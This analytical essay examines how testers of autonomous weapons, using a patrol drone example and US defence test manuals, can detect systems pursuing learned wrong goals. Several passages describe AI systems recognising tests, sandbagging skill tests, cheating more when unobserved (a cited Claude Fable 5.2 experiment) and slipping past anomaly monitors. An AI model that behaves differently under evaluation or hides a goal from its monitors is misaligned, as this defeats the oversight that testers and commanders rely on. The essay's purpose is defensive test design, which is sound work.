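Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It compares the accuracy of two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, and the other assumes that it acts at random.

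In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese at the left or right end. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also predicts the cheese's direction with 80% probability, so the score, using natural logarithms, is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score. That would match common sense, but it would also assume that the mouse isn't planning backwards.

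Rajcic and Søgaard change the example to expose problems. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that is wandering. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this covers the black hole depends on how the observer models the situation. Zero seems right in both cases, because neither trial provides any evidence. A flight with the vehicle parked at the road's end is uninformative for the same reason.

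Adding a second mouse makes behaviour even harder to interpret, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Researchers can model such situations with game theory, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Testers would have the same problem with a drone that faces an opponent.

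The most serious objection is that behaviour alone cannot settle how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not go to the cheese if it could only eat it later. Likewise, a drone might be aiming for the end of the road, the last lamp post or open ground. Further trials can separate any two descriptions, but there is always another to consider.

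In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed an agent on a small grid and enlarged its goal from one square to as many as four. As the goal became easier to reach, the best possible agent's score for that goal fell, because success was weaker evidence that it was trying. When they instead searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one they had given it.

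Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and choose suitable settings. They also say that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with the black hole, because it accounts for what the system can achieve.

Two test teams that agree on the candidate goals, the outcomes to record and the calculation will get the same score from the same flights. The score would mislead only if they presented it as a measure of how much the drone "has goals" in general. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in real settings. Counting how many flights end at each location is cruder but much easier.

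### Reading too much into striking episodes

Suppose the drone pauses above the vehicle for two seconds and then flies on to the end of the road. This behaviour alone does not show that the drone saw the vehicle and decided to ignore it, though anyone watching the video will be tempted to say so.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against this kind of interpretation. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a goal its makers did not intend, with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

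Drone testers can guard against each of these mistakes. They can log "paused for two seconds" without adding what they think the drone saw or decided. To avoid relying on one anecdote, they can count how often it pauses at the same spot when no vehicle is there. They can also write down their predictions before a cue-separation trial, so that they don't invent an explanation to fit the most memorable video. It would also help if the people who score the videos did not know which explanation the testers favoured.

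Counting how often a behaviour occurs matters more as the number of tests grows. A drone that does something odd at random on one flight in a hundred has an over 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 flights. Researchers who read thousands of transcripts from a language model will almost certainly find some that look like a plot.

The warning applies more to explanations of events than to the events. One recorded attack on the wrong target proves that the weapon can make such an attack, which may be reason enough to stop using it, but doesn't show why the attack happened or how often to expect another.

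Biologists have had a similar dispute about animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Heyes and Dickinson, who argued that researchers can test for intentions in animals only under strict laboratory conditions. On this view, approaching food is not enough to show that an animal intends to get it. The experiments with rats and levers described earlier are tests of this stricter kind.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

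Even a well-controlled test can mislead if the system recognises it as a test (evaluation awareness). *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system with a wrong goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so serves that goal. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens a test's validity, because behaviour under test may not show how the system will behave in use.

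Let a be the share of tests that the system recognises. Then

observed failure rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system recognises 80% of its tests as tests, and that it pursues a wrong goal in 5% of those and 40% of the rest. The testers will observe a failure rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. If the system never suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there could be 40%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

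A system could also disguise a wrong goal as a lack of skill by failing a skill test on purpose, which would lead testers to conclude that it does not meet the capability condition. Conversely, a system that treats a test as a game may do things in it that it would not do in real use, so testers cannot assume that the observed rate is a minimum.

Testers can check whether signs of a test change a system's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. In the small experiment by peralice described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated almost five times as often without such a sign as with it. If its behaviour without the sign is closer to its behaviour in use, a tester who ran only the version with the sign would have greatly underestimated its cheating.

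The unlabelled version may not match real use either, because a capable model may recognise a test from subtler signs, such as an unrealistic file name. Bellot and colleagues' condition requires a result above 1 from a calculation that multiplies by the share of observations in which the system believes the stakes are real. If every observation comes from a test that the system recognises, that share is zero and the condition cannot be met. In the worst case, an observer then cannot rule out anything about what the system will do when it believes the stakes are real.

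The patrol drone is too simple to reason about whether it is being tested, but it could still respond to features that occur only on a test range. If the range has white marker posts and the drone learned to search properly only when it sees them, it will pass every test there and fail on an ordinary road. Removing the posts for some flights would reveal this.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying systems in realistic simulations where several agents interact, much as pilots train in flight simulators, because it would be irresponsible to release a dangerous system to see what it does. They acknowledge that a simulation's value depends on how closely it resembles real use, which keeps changing. Evaluation awareness makes realism more important, since any difference from real use might help a system recognise the simulation.

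### What testers can still predict

Despite these objections, testers can still make predictions about a candidate goal they have named in advance. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not they actually hold that belief.

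On this view, "the drone aims for the road's end" is shorthand for a set of predictions. One might be that if the testers extend the road by 200 metres and park the vehicle halfway along, the drone will finish at the new end on at least nine flights out of ten. This prediction could easily be wrong, so it is worth testing. It follows from all three explanations in the table above, as long as the fixed rule refers to wherever the road ends.

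Someone deciding whether to field the drone therefore only needs to know that it will probably fly past vehicles parked along the road, whatever its actual goal. This prediction assumes conditions similar to those of the test and no sign that the drone behaves differently when tested. The engineer who has to repair the drone also needs to know the cause, because correcting a minus sign takes a few minutes, while retraining a network could take weeks.

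## What weapons testers are asked to measure today

Military testers record failures in categories that others define. If no category covers wrong goals, testers may record a drone that reliably flies to the end of the road as having poor navigation.

Weapons testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams test a design while it can still change, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. In operational testing, military users try the weapon in conditions close to real use. For the patrol drone, a developmental test might measure the maximum height from which the camera can detect the orange cross. An operational test might give the drone to a patrol unit for a week and count the vehicles the unit finds. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, publishes separate guidance for each stage.

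### Operational testing

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must collect data on how often a system does its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. When they test the AI model as part of the whole weapon, they must also characterise emergent behaviour. Tests of the model alone may cover its bias, variance and instability.

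Bias and variance are also the two parts of error-incoherence, but the manual gives no formula for them and its glossary doesn't define bias. The text lists them with security and safety. Since the glossary defines "equitable" AI as fair and unbiased, one test team could read "bias" as systematic error and another as unfairness. "Variance" is ambiguous too. The manual warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a team might measure how much those models differ without ever flying the same drone along the same road twice.

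The count of unintended tasks comes closest to detecting a goal failure. But it is the same for a drone that finishes over one patch of tarmac on 30 flights as for one that lands in 30 different fields. Testers can tell the two apart only if they choose to record where each flight ended.

The manual's glossary defines emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns or actions that arise from interactions between simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed. Nobody programmed the drone to seek the end of the road, so a tester could fairly record this as emergent behaviour. But the term would also cover a traffic jam in a drone swarm or a clever, useful search pattern. The requirement to characterise emergent behaviour also refers to systems that change as they take in new data, whereas the drone may have had its wrong goal since it left the simulator.

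Suppose testers fly two drones, 30 times each, past a vehicle parked halfway along the road. One drone has a colour-blind camera and the other aims for the end of the road.

| What the testers record | Colour-blind camera | Aims for the road's end |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task done correctly | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unintended task | Finished at the road's end, 30 times | Finished at the road's end, 30 times |
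| Bias and variance | High bias, almost no variance | High bias, almost no variance |
| Emergent behaviour | Perhaps, until someone checks the camera | Perhaps |

The entries are nearly identical, so the required measures would register the failure without separating a wrong goal from a fault.

Other parts of the manual could help more. They require testers to keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see. The dataset must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. These rules make it harder for a contractor to train a system to pass the test, but unfamiliar examples expose a wrong goal only if it would lead the system to behave differently on them than the right goal would.

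The manual also suggests checking which features occur together in a dataset and comparing the result with the place where the weapon will operate. If real vehicles park anywhere but the test vehicles are always at the end of the road, this check should reveal the difference. If real vehicles also usually park there, the dataset would match the operational environment and the check would not help. The drone could then pass the test with the wrong goal and fail in the rare case where a driver stops halfway.

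Program managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which may let testers tell a badly written objective from a goal the system picked up by accident. The contract terms the manual recommends cover training datasets, trained models and the settings used in training. They do not mention reward functions, the records a tester would most want for the drone.

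Differential testing, one of the recommended methods, could even falsely reassure testers. It compares similar systems and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Two drones trained in the same simulator would probably both fly to the end of the road, so the test would reveal no fault.

### The systems left out

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual's procedures concentrate on supervised learning, which the Department considers the most mature area. They therefore cover a classifier that detects snow when it should detect wolves, but not a drone trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which researchers have most clearly demonstrated goal failures.

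The exclusion seems reasonable, since requiring testers to use methods that don't exist would achieve little. The excluded weapons are still subject to operational testing under DoDI 5000.98, a general instruction that covers weapons of every kind and that the manual supplements. But the manual gives their testers no AI-specific procedures.

There is no sign that the Department has lifted the exclusion. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records the general instruction in December 2024, and its later entries up to April 2026 include no amendment to it. This is weak evidence, because those entries also omit the Department's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The test rules that the Department added in 2026 include the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February.

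The manual's definition of AI also hardly allows for a wrong goal. It describes a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but in a goal failure the system pursues an objective that no human defined.

### Developmental testing and the search for faults

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stage and is advisory. It applies to machine learning generally and does not list reinforcement learning among its exclusions, so a team testing the drone could use it. The glossary defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. This definition does not specify whose goals count, so a drone that reaches the road's end without help meets it as a fully successful autonomous system.

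One of the guidebook's methods is failure path testing, in which testers look for sequences of events that could end in an error. They feed the system invalid inputs, cut its network connection, exhaust its memory or make two processes compete for the same data. Then they check whether it logs the error, recovers and keeps working with reduced functions. The guidebook's reason for using the method is that "software faults, bugs, or poor designs" can cause failures in many ways.

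This is a good way to find a malfunction, but the drone with the wrong goal would do well in it. It has no error to log, and it might handle a lost connection perfectly before continuing to the wrong place. The guidebook does recommend that teams review past failures for patterns, and thirty misses in the same spot would be an obvious one if the failure reports included the location.

Automated outlier search has a similar gap. The software runs a model of the system through many simulated conditions to find results far from the average, or places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. Testers then concentrate their real flights there. A colour-blind drone and a drone with a wrong goal both finish at the road's end wherever the vehicle stands, so their results don't vary and the search is unlikely to flag them. The search would work better if it measured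 the distance between the drone and the vehicle, which grows as the vehicle moves away from the road's end.

Automatic domain randomisation comes closer to a cue-separation trial. An algorithm generates many test scenes by varying the weather, lighting, terrain and sensor noise, as well as the position, speed and size of objects. If a team lets the algorithm vary the vehicle's position, the drone's wrong goal should appear quickly. If the team randomises only the weather and lighting, a thousand scenes could all have the vehicle at the road's end. The guidebook leaves the choice to the testers but warns them about unintended biases in the randomisation, which would include always placing the vehicle in the same spot.

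The guidebook also advises teams to compare autonomous systems with trained human operators. If a pilot finds the vehicle on every flight, the task was feasible. This does not satisfy the capability condition, because the drone may lack the pilot's skill.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Cognitive instrumentation is the guidebook's most directly relevant method for diagnosis. Engineers build recording tools into the system to capture its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the path it took to each decision. Testers then trace a failure to perception, reasoning or decision-making. According to the Department of Defense, this lets them distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data, and sensor or hardware problems.

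That list does not include a learned wrong goal. Suppose the recordings show that the drone detected the vehicle, placed it correctly on its map and then chose the road's end. Its sensors worked and its code ran as written, so the tester would have to call the problem an inadequate algorithm or insufficient training data.

Both labels are plausible, but either could lead an engineer to the wrong fix. The drone's training data were insufficient in the sense that they included no flights with the vehicle elsewhere. But an engineer who reads "insufficient training data" may simply order more flights from the same simulator, which would reward the wrong goal again. One who reads "inadequate algorithm" might replace a planner that works well. A more useful entry would name the two features that always appeared together in training.

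The guidebook's method is better than its list of causes. If a system keeps its map and its choice of destination in separate modules, the recordings should show whether a miss began with a wrong map or a wrong choice. The guidebook also describes a test user interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults or override the control algorithms. They could use it to enter the correct label for an aid convoy by hand, to tell a classifier fault from an aim that doesn't depend on the label.

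A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no such modules, and the guidebook acknowledges that recordings may not be enough to explain AI components. It also says that engineers have to design the recording system into the weapon, which can be expensive, and that few resources exist to help them. Buyers who want recordings therefore have to ask for them early, probably before anyone suspects a wrong goal.

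The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, a companion guidebook from February 2025, lists emergent behaviour, human-machine teaming and users' trust as areas that testers should report on to developers. The autonomous systems guidebook defines emergent behaviour as "coherent patterns of high-level system behavior" that would be hard to predict from the components. This definition fits the drone better than the operational manual's does because it requires the behaviour to be coherent. It still covers both good and bad surprises, though, and a malfunction such as a bent compass can also produce a coherent pattern.

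### Do growth curves assume that systems improve?

The autonomous systems guidebook also recommends performance growth curves. Testers count major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, plot each count over time, and estimate when the system will be good enough. The technique comes from reliability engineering, where a team tests a machine, repairs what breaks and tests it again.

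One standard model from that field, known as Crow-AMSAA, shows what such a curve assumes. It expects the total number of failures after T hours of testing to be

N(T) = λ × T^β

Here λ sets the scale and β the trend. Suppose the drone misses 20 times in its first 100 hours and 40 times in its first 400. Then β is 0.5 and λ is 2. The expected gap between misses grows from 10 hours at hour 100 to 20 hours at hour 400, and the model predicts 60 misses by hour 900. A β of 1 would mean a steady rate of misses, and a β above 1 would mean a rising rate.

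The mathematics therefore allows for a system that gets worse. People expect progress because of how they use the curves. The Department of Defense describes them as a way to measure improvement and predict when a system will reach a suitable level of performance, though it also mentions that they can reveal lagging systems and degradation trends. A manager who has promised a delivery date may be slow to believe that a system is getting worse, even when the curve shows it.

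Adding different failures together can hide one. Suppose three successive versions of the drone each make 100 flights.

| Version | Crashes | Flights that wrongly finish at the road's end | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 29 |

The total falls with each version, but flights to the wrong place more than double. A team that follows the guidebook and plots incorrect decisions separately from losses of control would see this rise. The team would still have to find the cause, because better steering also brings a colour-blind drone to the wrong place more often.

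The guidebook notes that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. This matters more when failures come from a wrong goal than when they come from worn bearings. If the vehicle was at the road's end for all of the first 900 hours, the curve may be smooth and fit the data well but be useless for predicting what happens elsewhere.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, ranks above the test manuals. The 2012 edition's list of causes of failure does not include a learned wrong goal. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition's definition of "failure" repeats such a list.

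The 2023 edition may soon be obsolete. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. The new version was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

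A yearly review could add learned goals to the list of causes, but the memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that compresses testing. Cue-separation trials would be easy to cut from a short schedule, because a system can look nearly perfect without them.

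Congress is also considering rules for AI and autonomous weapons. The Senate draft is detailed, the House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, and final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. That will make it hard for outsiders to judge the effect of any new wording.

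Segye Ilbo, citing the Washington Post, reports that UN negotiators in September dropped draft wording that would have required AI weapons to operate predictably and reliably. Such a requirement would have supported this kind of testing. Anonymous sources attributed the removal to late edits led by US and Russian diplomats.

### Staff, speed and selection

Applying good categories also takes staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. It also reports that the division that helps staff follow the Pentagon's responsible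 AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the monitoring result is especially worrying for wrong goals, because a goal that matched the intended one throughout testing may first diverge from it in the field. Without monitoring in the field, nobody will notice that the drone has started to pass vehicles by.

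The Pentagon's head of operational testing decides whether programs under special oversight may depart from the operational manual. Carroll Quade signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, as "Director (PTDO)", short for "performing the duties of". An acting director can insist on hard tests but may have less authority in a dispute with a program that wants to skip them.

Meanwhile, the pressure to field systems quickly has increased. Under Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched in September 2026, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems the military buys in quantity, according to a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Selecting for demonstrated performance is sensible, and it should remove systems that break or lack skill. Whether it removes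 systems with wrong goals depends on how the competitions are designed. If every contest puts the target at the end of a road, a drone whose goal is to reach the end of the road, rather than the target, may well win.

Reusing old test results carries a related risk. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official release reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes new rules for weapons that defend against drones. Once a system has passed its weapons safety review, the services will not review it again in the same configuration and for the same use unless a "material change" brings a new risk. This is reasonable for malfunctions, since an unchanged radio should work as well at one base as at another. But a new site can expose a wrong goal in an unchanged learned system by separating two features that always went together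 before. The rule works for such systems only if officials treat new surroundings as a material change.

### Counting the harm, whatever its cause

A practical tester might object that the missing category hardly matters. Suppose the company builds an armed version of the drone. If testers record every unintended engagement, meaning every attack on something the commander did not want to attack, they catch the harm whether a loose wire or a wrong goal caused it. This objection is consistent with the stated purpose of Directive 3000.09, which is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, since people can try to prevent a failure without first explaining it.

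This is enough for some decisions. A commander who learns that the drone attacked the wrong lorry can ground it without waiting for a diagnosis. Certifiers can also limit its use. The autonomous systems guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which a system is approved for one task at a time, much as a trainee is. Certifiers could therefore approve the drone only for use against vehicles at the end of a road.

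Runtime assurance also works regardless of why the system misbehaves. Engineers wrap the learned system in a simpler, deterministic program that monitors it and takes over if it crosses a limit. For the armed drone, the wrapper might block any attack unless a separate camera confirms the orange cross. It would stop an attack on an unmarked lorry whether the drone was colour-blind or aiming for the end of the road. The Department of Defense recommends the method even for systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but warns that the safe limits are difficult to define and to check in real time.

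Counting harm works less well when harm is rare. The armed drone could fly past its target to the end of an empty road 50 times without an unintended engagement, because nobody was there. A tester who counted only attacks would record no problem until a lorry happened to be parked there, even though the cause was present on every flight.

A test record without errors also applies only to conditions similar to those tested. If a weapon makes 300 independent attacks without hitting the wrong target, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% in similar conditions. That range of conditions can be fairly broad for random hardware faults, but if the weapon has a wrong goal, moving the target by 200 metres may raise the error rate from zero to nearly 100%.

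The cause also matters when engineers choose a safeguard. Suppose each drone's camera fails on 5% of flights. If a second drone checks the target with its own camera, and the failures are independent, both cameras will fail on only 0.25% of flights. But if both drones learned the same wrong goal from the same simulator, they will choose the same wrong place every time, and the second drone will make operators more confident without catching the error.

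Anomaly monitors have the same weakness. They can detect an overheating motor because it looks different from a healthy one. But a drone that heads for the end of the road looks just as it did on hundreds of successful test flights, so a monitor trained on those flights has no anomaly to act on.

The operational manual tells testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version if it behaves badly. This helps if the latest update introduced a bug, but it may not help if the system has a wrong goal. If every version trained in the same simulator, the earlier one probably has the same wrong goal and is only slower to reach it.

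## Turning the markers into test metrics for weapons

When an autonomous system fails unexpectedly, testers have to work out whether a good policy met an unusual case or a bad policy behaved as usual. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. The markers can help solve it, but only if two test teams would calculate the same number from the same flights.

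The five metrics in this section are proposals, and nobody has validated them on a weapon. Most of the trial designs come from published experiments, but the formulas are new unless the table names a source. All the results for the patrol drone are invented.

| Metric | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Failed runs that end at the candidate goal ÷ all failed runs | New here, adapted from the error-incoherence of Hägele and colleagues |
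| Cue-separation share | Cue-separation trials that end at the candidate goal ÷ all cue-separation trials | Trial design from Langosco and colleagues; the formula is a simple proportion |
| Re-routing share | Share of blocked runs that detour to the candidate goal − share of open runs that take the same detour | New here |
| Slope across versions | Change in cue-separation share ÷ change in separately measured skill | New here, based on the argument of Ngo and colleagues |
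| Agreement | 1 − the gap between the cue-separation shares in announced and unannounced trials | New here |

All five metrics depend on the system's behaviour. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) instead proposes a "trustworthiness metric" for Pentagon testers that scores a project with checklists, covering, for example, whether the requirements specify how to monitor the AI model and whether end users helped to write those requirements. It produces recommendations for the test plan. This could improve planning, but a contractor could satisfy every item on the requirements checklist and still deliver a drone that flies to the end of the road.

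### Concentration: where the failures end

Before the first flight, testers draw a circle, perhaps 15 metres wide, around the candidate goal. If they drew it afterwards, they could make it large enough to include every failure. They then fly the drone at least 30 times past a vehicle parked in one place, keeping the light, weather and software the same, and log where each flight ends. If 28 flights fail and 26 of those end inside the circle, the concentration is 26 ÷ 28, or 93%.

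The minimum of 30 follows Hägele and colleagues' experiments, but the precision of the concentration estimate depends on the number of failures. A drone that fails on one flight in ten will produce about three failures in 30 flights. If all three finish at the end of the road, the 95% confidence interval for the concentration still runs from 29% to 100%. If 27 out of 30 failures finish there, the interval narrows to between 73% and 98%, but collecting 30 failures would take about 300 flights.

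Concentration is the easiest of the five metrics to obtain, because testers can often calculate it from old logs if those logs include the finishing points. To cover persistence as well, they can repeat the set from a different takeoff point, and a drone with a bent compass would then finish somewhere else. A drone with a colour-blind camera will still score like one with a wrong goal, because it also ends every search at the end of the road.

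### Cue-separation share: moving the vehicle away from the road's end

For this metric, the testers park the vehicle well short of the road's end, leave the end empty, and count the flights that finish there. They should use many parking places, because 30 flights past the same lay-by mostly measure the weapon's behaviour at that lay-by.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored each of their trained agents on 256 levels that separated the two goals. They also kept the maze and the agent's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions to map where each agent succeeded. Drone testers could make the same kind of map in a simulator. If the drone finds the vehicle only within 20 metres of the road's end, its goal may be to reach the road's end. If it misses the vehicle only in patches under trees, poor visibility is the more likely cause.

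Testers also need to check the capability condition at each parking place. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes automatic checks of perception, memory, planning and decision for navigation agents, and attributes each failure to exactly one of them. It has no category for a wrong goal, so it would probably classify the drone's choice of the end of the road as a decision error. Testers could still use the perception check to see whether the drone recognised the vehicle.

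Testers can also use the goal-directedness score of Everitt and colleagues to check whether they have underestimated a system's skills. A score above 1 means that they have, because the system did better than its measured skills should allow. If a drone failed to recognise the cross from 50 metres in the skill test but regularly finds vehicles from that height, either the test was faulty or the drone held back.

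Most of the effort goes into thinking of the right feature to separate. If a drone seeks a warning sign rather than the vehicle beside it, a trial that moves the two together will produce a misleadingly low share.

### Re-routing share: blocking the way to the wrong place

The testers fly the same scene with and without a net across the road beyond the vehicle, leaving a side street open in both cases. Suppose 18 of 20 drones pass the vehicle and reach the road's end by the side street when the net is there, and one of 20 takes the side street when it isn't. The re-routing share is 90% − 5%, or 85 percentage points.

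Subtracting the open runs corrects for aimless wandering but not for a programmed fallback or a learned reflex, so the obstacle has to be one that neither could handle. This makes the metric expensive, because each scene needs a net that holds, a detour that the drone hasn't practised, and a safety plan for unexpected flight paths. Once a contractor has seen the nets, it can also train the drone to get around them.

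The drone may score low only because it is bad at finding detours, or high only because it is still searching for a vehicle it failed to recognise.

### Slope: three versions of one drone

Suppose the company delivers three versions of the drone. Testers fly each version in 100 ordinary trials, with the vehicle at the end of the road, and in 100 trials with the vehicle parked halfway along it. A flight succeeds if the drone finishes within five metres of the vehicle.

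Success in ordinary trials rises from 70% to 85% to 95% across the three versions. In the cue-separation trials, the drone flies to the empty end of the road on 50%, then 70%, then 90% of flights, and finds the vehicle on 20%, then 15%, then 5%. The remaining flights crash or run out of battery. A manager who saw only the ordinary trial results would probably approve the third version.

The table compares this pattern with those that other faults would produce.

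| Cause | Success in ordinary trials | Separated: finishes at empty road's end | Separated: finds the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 70 → 85 → 95% | 50 → 70 → 90% | 20 → 15 → 5% |
| Sensor offset of ten metres | 0% throughout | 0% throughout | 0% throughout, but 70 → 85 → 95% finish ten metres to one side |
| Poor search skill that improves | 70 → 85 → 95% | 50 → 30 → 10% | 20 → 55 → 85% |
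| Poor search skill, only steering improves | 70 → 85 → 95% | 50 → 61 → 68% | 20 → 24 → 27% |

The sensor offset is easy to recognise because the drone's finishing point moves with the vehicle. Poor search skill is also easy to recognise if the company has been improving it, because the drone then arrives at the empty road's end less often.

The last row is harder to interpret, because a drone that cannot search also reaches the road's end more often if only its steering improves. Its arrivals there rise in proportion to its success in ordinary trials, from 50% to about 68% (50 × 95 ÷ 70). The drone with the wrong goal reaches 90%, more than better steering would explain. Among its flights that reached any destination, the share that went to the road's end grew from 71% to 82% to 95%.

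This growing preference is consistent with further training in a simulator where reaching the end of the road always earns full reward. But the same training could also have weakened what little the drone had learned about searching, so the testers need to check whether each version of the drone can recognise the cross.

To calculate the slope, they also need a measure of skill. They can't use success in ordinary trials, because the drone can succeed there by pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose they use an obstacle course over open ground instead, and the share of drones that complete it rises from 60% to 90% between the first and third versions. The slope is then (90 − 50) ÷ (90 − 60), or about 1.3. Its sign matters more than its size, because the size depends on how hard the course is.

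With 30 cue-separation flights per version instead of 100, the rise from 50% to 70% would have a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 44 points, so the testers could not be sure that anything had changed. The larger rise from the first version to the third would be clear, with an interval of 19 to 61 points. Testers who compare each version only with the previous one could therefore miss a steady trend. With 100 flights per version, the interval for the smaller rise narrows to between 7 and 33 points.

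Testers should also fly the same scenes with every version, since a change of scenes could create or hide a slope.

### Agreement: announced and unannounced trials

The last metric compares trials that the system can recognise as tests with trials that it supposedly cannot. For a weapon that uses a language model, testers could add or remove a line that announces the test. For the patrol drone, they could put up or take down the white marker posts that stand only on test ranges. The scenes should otherwise be identical.

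In the small experiment by peralice described earlier, an announcement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate by 27 percentage points, so the same formula gives an agreement of 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. For Fable 5.1, whose rate fell by 4 points, the agreement is 0.96.

Low agreement shows that the announced trials misrepresent how the system otherwise behaves, but high agreement might only mean that the system recognised both sets as tests. A system that always recognises a test and always behaves well in one would score a perfect 1.

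Small gaps also take many trials to detect. Testers would need about 430 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%.

### How much a positive result proves

When a test looks for something rare, it can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the systems it flags. Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that checks routes for mines. It correctly identifies 99 of 100 mined routes and 95 of 100 clear ones, which a naive analyst would call 97% accuracy. Its warnings are correct 69% of the time if one route in ten is mined, but only 17% of the time if one in a hundred is, because most warnings then come from the many clear routes.

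Wrong goals may also be rare compared with broken parts and missing skills. Suppose 5% of failing systems have a wrong goal, and that a marker appears in 90% of those systems and 20% of the rest. Then

P(wrong goal | marker) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.19

A positive result therefore raises the probability of a wrong goal from 5% to only about 19%. A negative result is more decisive, lowering it to about 0.7%.

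The 5% base rate is invented. Porter and colleagues recommend that analysts who don't know a base rate calculate the answer for a range of possible values. If 1% of failing systems have a wrong goal, a failing system that tests positive has a 4% chance of having one, and if 20% do, the chance is 53%. A test report should show this range instead of a single figure.

The markers are not independent, so combining them adds less confidence than it would if they were. With independent markers that had the same error rates, two positive results would raise the probability of a wrong goal to 52%, and four would raise it to 96%. But a colour-blind camera alone can produce all four. A drone with this fault concentrates its failures at the road's end, flies there in cue-separation trials, finds a way round the net and gets there more often as its steering improves.

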